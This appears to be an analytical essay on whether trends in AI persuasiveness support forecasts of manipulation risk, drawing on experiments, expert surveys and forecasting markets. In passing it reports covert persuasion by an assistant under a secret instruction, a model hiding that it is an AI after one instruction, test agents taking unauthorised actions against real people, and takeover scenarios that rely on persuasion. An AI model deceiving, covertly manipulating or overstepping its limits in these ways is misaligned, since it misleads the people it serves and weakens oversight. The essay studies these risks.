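| Attempt to Persuade Eval | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

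## Do the trends support forecasts of manipulation risk?

Several people have forecast that AI will become dangerously persuasive, and one of the best-known forecasts predates most of the experiments. The measured trends support the narrower prediction that models will keep getting somewhat better at changing opinions in short text conversations. They are weak evidence about what happens when a model talks to someone for years, when it speaks aloud, or when deceiving a single person is enough.

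### The forecasts

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Tadepalli quotes this and an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expected "super persuasive super intelligences" to win over many people at once, possibly including himself.

Neither post defines superhuman persuasion. If beating skilled people in a short text conversation is enough, Altman's forecast has come true. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies of their comparison with experts. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 percentage points (pp), compared with 13.9 pp for AI. Each persuader held few conversations, so the method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average and could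 hide an exceptional persuader. But even without that adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) sets a much higher bar. A superhuman persuader would not have to hypnotise anyone, but it would be clearly better than the best people at several important kinds of influence, for example better at politics than Bill Clinton and better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. By this standard, Linch places current AI within the human range and thinks it is reasonably likely to exceed that range soon. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important abilities to worry about because many of the earliest ways AI could take power from people depend on it. Even without a takeover, persuasive AI could leave people with false beliefs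 just when they have to make good decisions about AI.

After reports that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before that research is fully automated. This moves Linch away from the order of events that Altman predicted. *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives an evolutionary argument for the reverse order. Persuading others has long helped people to reproduce, so evolution has probably made humans good at it, but there was no such pressure to be good at mathematics. An AI would therefore surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion. The same discussion cites models' success on r/changemyview as evidence against the argument.

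Simon argues that being persuasive is easy for AI, but getting someone's attention is hard and shifting an established opinion is harder still. Simon expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their field experiment and argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Expert opinion does not settle the question. In *Persuasion Undermining Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed selected researchers about how AI persuasion could weaken human control of AI. The researchers disagreed widely about the riskiest scenarios because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report, a broad expert assessment, finds that content from models with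 more computing power changed more minds in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale.

Forecasting websites make more precise predictions, but about narrower questions. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) concerned whether OpenAI would rate a model as a high persuasion risk, before safeguards, by the end of that year. In February, ten forecasters put the chance at 41%, up from 40% when there were eight forecasters, whose range was 30 to 52%. Two months after the question closed, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, so the outcome could no longer provide much evidence about the models.

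Another question, Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), is about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray one another. The median forecast was January 2026 when 96 people had answered, and Metaculus now gives July 2027, with 101 answers. This delay of about 18 months is weak evidence about persuasion, because a player also has to plan good moves, and an AI can't be revealed as superhuman until somebody runs a convincing match.

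### Does the compute curve apply to models with different training?

Persuasiveness rises by about 1.6 pp per tenfold increase in compute when models are trained in roughly the same way. This trend is the most tempting one to extrapolate because developers announce their data centres years ahead, but a change in training can move a model well above or below the trend line. With a reward model, for example, Llama 8B was more persuasive than an ordinary model that used fifty times as much compute.

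In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned records of people persuading each other into practice environments for small models. They based their approach on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal and a rational listener updates their beliefs. Training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, made the models significantly more persuasive. This shows that such training can work, but not how many people it would persuade, because the listeners in the study were not people.

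A forecaster would therefore want a curve showing how a model's effect on people changes with the amount of persuasion training, but nobody has published one. Such training is probably limited by a shortage of data on which conversations change minds. The UK's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts from the expert comparison, partly because somebody could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a persuasive model. A company with millions of users needs such data less, since it can observe which replies lead to a purchase or another hour of conversation.

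A small developer could therefore build a more persuasive model than the compute curve predicts. The next large model may also be no more persuasive than earlier ones, because its developer may train it to refuse, to be brief, or to present both sides.

### Is there a ceiling?

If people start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale, that average can rise by at most 50 points. The most persuasive combination in the political experiments achieved 16 points, so the scale allows for much larger effects. Some individuals move very far, such as a woman whose rating went from 0 to 84.7 after talking to an AI, a case that opens a *Science* news feature and is recounted by 虎嗅网. Others barely move at all. In the comparison with experts, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's position, so about half did not. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already leaned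 towards the position (3.7 pp, compared with 8.7 pp among those who leaned against it), perhaps because they had less room to move.

Reading time may limit persuasion well below the arithmetical ceiling. In the comparison with experts, persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of factual claims. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 pp. If the drop in claims explained the whole loss, a further gain of 4.2 pp at full speed would take another threefold increase, to about 114 claims (37 × 37 ÷ 12). The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, so at the same density it would need nearly 5,900. Reading alone would take about 25 minutes at 240 words a minute, whereas the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

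By this rough calculation, models can become only a little more persuasive by adding more facts to a short chat. They could still improve by choosing facts better, since a model that reliably found the one fact that mattered to each listener could persuade with fewer facts. The experiments have not shown how much more persuasive this would make them.

Evolution may also have limited how easily people can be persuaded. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early essay on the subject, argues that we should expect people to be hard to talk into important actions through short contact with someone they have no reason to trust, since anyone so gullible would have fared badly. This fits the experiments, where models shifted opinions on bus fares more readily than on presidential candidates. The argument is less reassuring about persuaders people trust, and humans did not evolve to deal with an opponent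 that can write 300 words in under a second. No experiment has found a level at which persuasiveness stops rising, but there are good reasons to expect diminishing returns in short text conversations.

### Does success in text carry over to other settings?

AI beat the debaters and canvassers mainly by delivering more information, so the result is a good guide only to settings where more information helps. A speaking model would lose much of this advantage, because the AI's average written reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen that long without interrupting.

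Human persuaders may gain little from being seen and heard. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large recent studies which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A spoken contest between current models and expert humans might therefore end close to a tie, but nobody has run one.

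The effects of long relationships are even harder to predict. In the comparison with experts, all the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. Much persuasion takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective when the people already know each other. AI's lead over strangers may not hold against someone the listener trusts. On the other hand, *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that the main limit on persuasion today is people's time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but each of them can be close to only a few people. An AI could keep up relationships with millions, so it could have a large effect on opinion even if it were no more persuasive than an ordinary friend.

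The evidence on relationships with AI is too limited to decide between these views. In one experiment, people trusted an AI more than its human counterparts after a week of texting. In another, eight weeks with a familiar assistant barely changed participants' political views. We can't infer much from either experiment about an assistant that someone has relied on for five years.

Conversations with a single chatbot cannot test the risk from coordinated agents. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that messages with modest individual effects can do damage in large volumes, and that the large volume makes coordinated activity harder to identify. A single chatbot that told people their neighbours agreed with it was no more persuasive than one simply asked to persuade. But a hundred seemingly independent accounts could make such agreement look real. Linch includes this among the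 abilities that matter, giving the example of a general who joins a coup after being falsely convinced that all the other generals support it.

Such accounts would have to hide that they are run by AI, which appears to be easy. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time. Adding one instruction never to do so reduced this to under 5%. But hiding a hundred accounts would not ensure that they persuade anyone, and experimenters have not yet measured how much many agents add to the effect of one.

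### From one conversation to a whole population

To see what the laboratory effects might mean for an election, we can multiply three numbers:

lasting change in the population = immediate effect × share of people reached × share of the effect that persists.

Suppose a campaign texts every voter about a policy question a month before a referendum. If 1.7% of voters reply, as in the campaign Tadepalli describes, a conversation moves people by 10 pp, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, then the average shift across all voters is 10 × 0.017 × 0.4 = 0.068 pp. This generously assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation.

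The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| What changes | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 2.5 pp, as for presidential candidates | 0.017 pp | 16 pp, as for the most persuasive combination | 0.11 pp |
| Share reached | 0.17%, if the campaign can text only one voter in ten | 0.007 pp | 17%, if ten times as many reply | 0.68 pp |
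| Share that persists | 14%, as after about ten months | 0.024 pp | 100%, if people vote straight afterwards | 0.17 pp |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but reach matters most because it can change the most. Persistence can rise by a factor of at most 2.5, since it cannot exceed 100%, while the share of people reached could in principle rise almost sixtyfold. Ten times the compute would raise the immediate effect only from 10 to about 11.6 pp, and the final result from 0.068 to 0.079 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital content in general, where exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does.

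The change would range from less than a thousandth of a percentage point, with all three numbers at their low values, to 2.7 points, enough to decide many elections, with all three at their high values. Most of that range would remain even if we knew exactly how persuasive the next model will be.

The central estimate is small but not always negligible. If a one-point shift on the scale gains one vote per hundred people, a shift of 0.068 pp gains about 3,400 votes in an electorate of five million. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close race. But if the opposing campaign uses an equally good model, the two effects may largely cancel.

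#### Why the three numbers are not independent

The covert field experiment suggests that increasing reach can reduce the other factors in the calculation, which treats reach as independent of them. In the experiment, one open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), and the secret instruction exposed an additional 51% of people to an argument. If 40% of the effect had persisted, the formula would predict 0.36 × 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.073 SD. The measured effect was 0.034 SD, less than half as much. The assistant reached most people, but with only a sentence or two at a time.

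People who raise politics with a chatbot may be the hardest to persuade because, as Velez and colleagues note, they are probably the most politically engaged and tend to hold firm opinions. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the midterm elections, even though the experiment ran during the campaign. A forecaster who combines the reach of a popular assistant with the effect of a 14-minute debate will therefore overestimate the assistant's influence.

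### Harms that an average misses

Fraudsters can profit without changing average opinion. Suppose, using invented figures, that they send convincing AI-written messages to a million people and one in 10,000 loses £20,000. That would mean 100 victims and £2 million in losses. At that rate, an experiment with 10,000 participants would find one victim on average, and could easily find none.

The AI Security Institute lists real uses of this kind. People linked to governments have reportedly used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and extremist groups have reportedly used it to expand recruitment. One successful applicant could give a hostile state access to a company's systems, and one recruit could kill someone. In August 2026, the institute also reported that its own test agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations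 in a few runs. In each case, the number of people persuaded is a poor measure of the harm.

The calculation also leaves out influence over a key decision-maker. A minister might already consult an AI about whether to approve a weapon, or a laboratory director about whether a new model is safe. The share reached is then 100%, and the effect has to last only until the person signs, so limited reach and fading no longer reduce the effect as they do across a population.

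*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting such an AI will normally be in a decision-maker's interest because its advice is usually good, so the usual picture of a salesman persuading a reluctant customer doesn't apply. The risk depends on whether the person notices and investigates the one time the advice is bad. The eight-week field experiment comes closest to testing this, because participants had used the assistant for a month of everyday tasks and had come to trust it slightly more. But none of them had to make an important decision on its advice.

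Human advisers have always had agendas, and sensible leaders consult several of them. Consulting several should still protect leaders from manipulation with AI, as long as they can follow the arguments and the advisers are independent. It protects them less if the subject is too technical to follow, or if every adviser consults the same model.

### The case for worry

The best reason to worry despite the weak field results is that nobody has yet made a strong attempt in the field that researchers could measure. The assistant in the eight-week experiment had a restrained instruction, argued about one issue and had no training in persuasion. Most campaigns have barely tried conversational AI. A company could combine persuasion training, years of memory and an audience that returns every day, and no measured result rules out a large effect from this.

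People may also be poor at protecting themselves from false claims. In the comparison with experts, listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on those who build and deploy the models. These companies could also decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

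One reply is that a stronger attempt would be easier to notice. In the field experiment, participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD more likely than an ordinary chat to be an attempt at persuasion, but the covert conversation only 0.13 SD more likely. Velez and colleagues also reran the opening messages of covert conversations with the open instruction. A model that predicts users' preferences scored the resulting replies 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing them, and an effort to slant answers on many topics at once would leave more evidence for auditors to find.

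This reply is convincing when applied to a company that competes for customers and steers them on politics. It is much weaker when applied to a fraudster, who needs each victim only once, or to a government that controls the only chatbot its citizens can use. People also tend to tolerate open persuasion when it comes with something they want, as shoppers do.

### The case against

The best reason for calm is that persuasive skill has rarely been what limits influence. People ignore most messages, seldom talk about politics and return to their old opinions within weeks. Velez and colleagues cite work dating back to 1959 that found larger persuasion effects in experiments than outside them. 虎嗅网 observes that new communication technologies have repeatedly raised similar fears, and that their effects have often been smaller than feared. If AI already matched professionals at the whole job of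 persuasion, those professionals should be adopting it quickly. Linch, though worried, notes that industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other white-collar industries do, and far less than software engineering does.

Part of this argument weakens as people's habits change. Earlier media had to compete for attention, whereas people choose to go to a chatbot and tell it what they want. 虎嗅网 adds that if AI became the usual way to search, shop and get political information, even small effects from each interaction could give its owner a great deal of power. This assumes that small effects add up, but the eight-week experiment found no sign that they do.

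For mass political persuasion, forecasts of small effects are currently better supported than forecasts of large ones, because they rest on measurements of how many people the messages reach and how quickly the effects fade, and on a direct field test. This evidence has little bearing on fraud or on advice to decision-makers, where the persuader already has the target's attention or needs only a few successes.

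### The next one or two generations

Some forecasts are fairly safe. The best new models will almost certainly still out-persuade most people in text conversations with paid participants about policies they have no firm views on. Giving the model a short demographic profile of the participant will probably add little to its persuasiveness, and most of the change in participants' views will probably fade within months. How developers train a model and how users instruct it will probably matter more than a tenfold increase in compute.

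A forecaster can also roughly bound the size of the effect. AI moved people by 13.9 pp in the first two studies of the comparison with experts. Suppose the next generation uses ten times the compute, which adds 1.6 pp, and gains as much from post-training as GPT-4o did in seven months, which adds 3.5 pp. The effect on the same test would then be about 19 pp, and a second such generation would raise it to 24 pp. Both assumptions are generous, so a result well above 25 pp within two generations would be a sign of something new, such as large-scale training in persuasion. No improvement would be less surprising than that, since newer models were no better than older ones at winning signatures.

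It is much harder to predict how readily a particular model will manipulate people, because developers can change this in a single release. To forecast harm to users, we need to estimate the model's tendency to manipulate, its ability to do so, and how soon anyone could remove the safeguards from a comparable open model.

The available data cannot support a predicted date for superhuman persuasion in Linch's broad sense, or an estimate of AI's effect on an election several years away. They also cannot support forecasts of persuasion by voice, over years of companionship, or by many agents working together. Researchers have at most a few isolated results on these kinds of persuasion, and identifying a trend requires running the same test on several generations of models.
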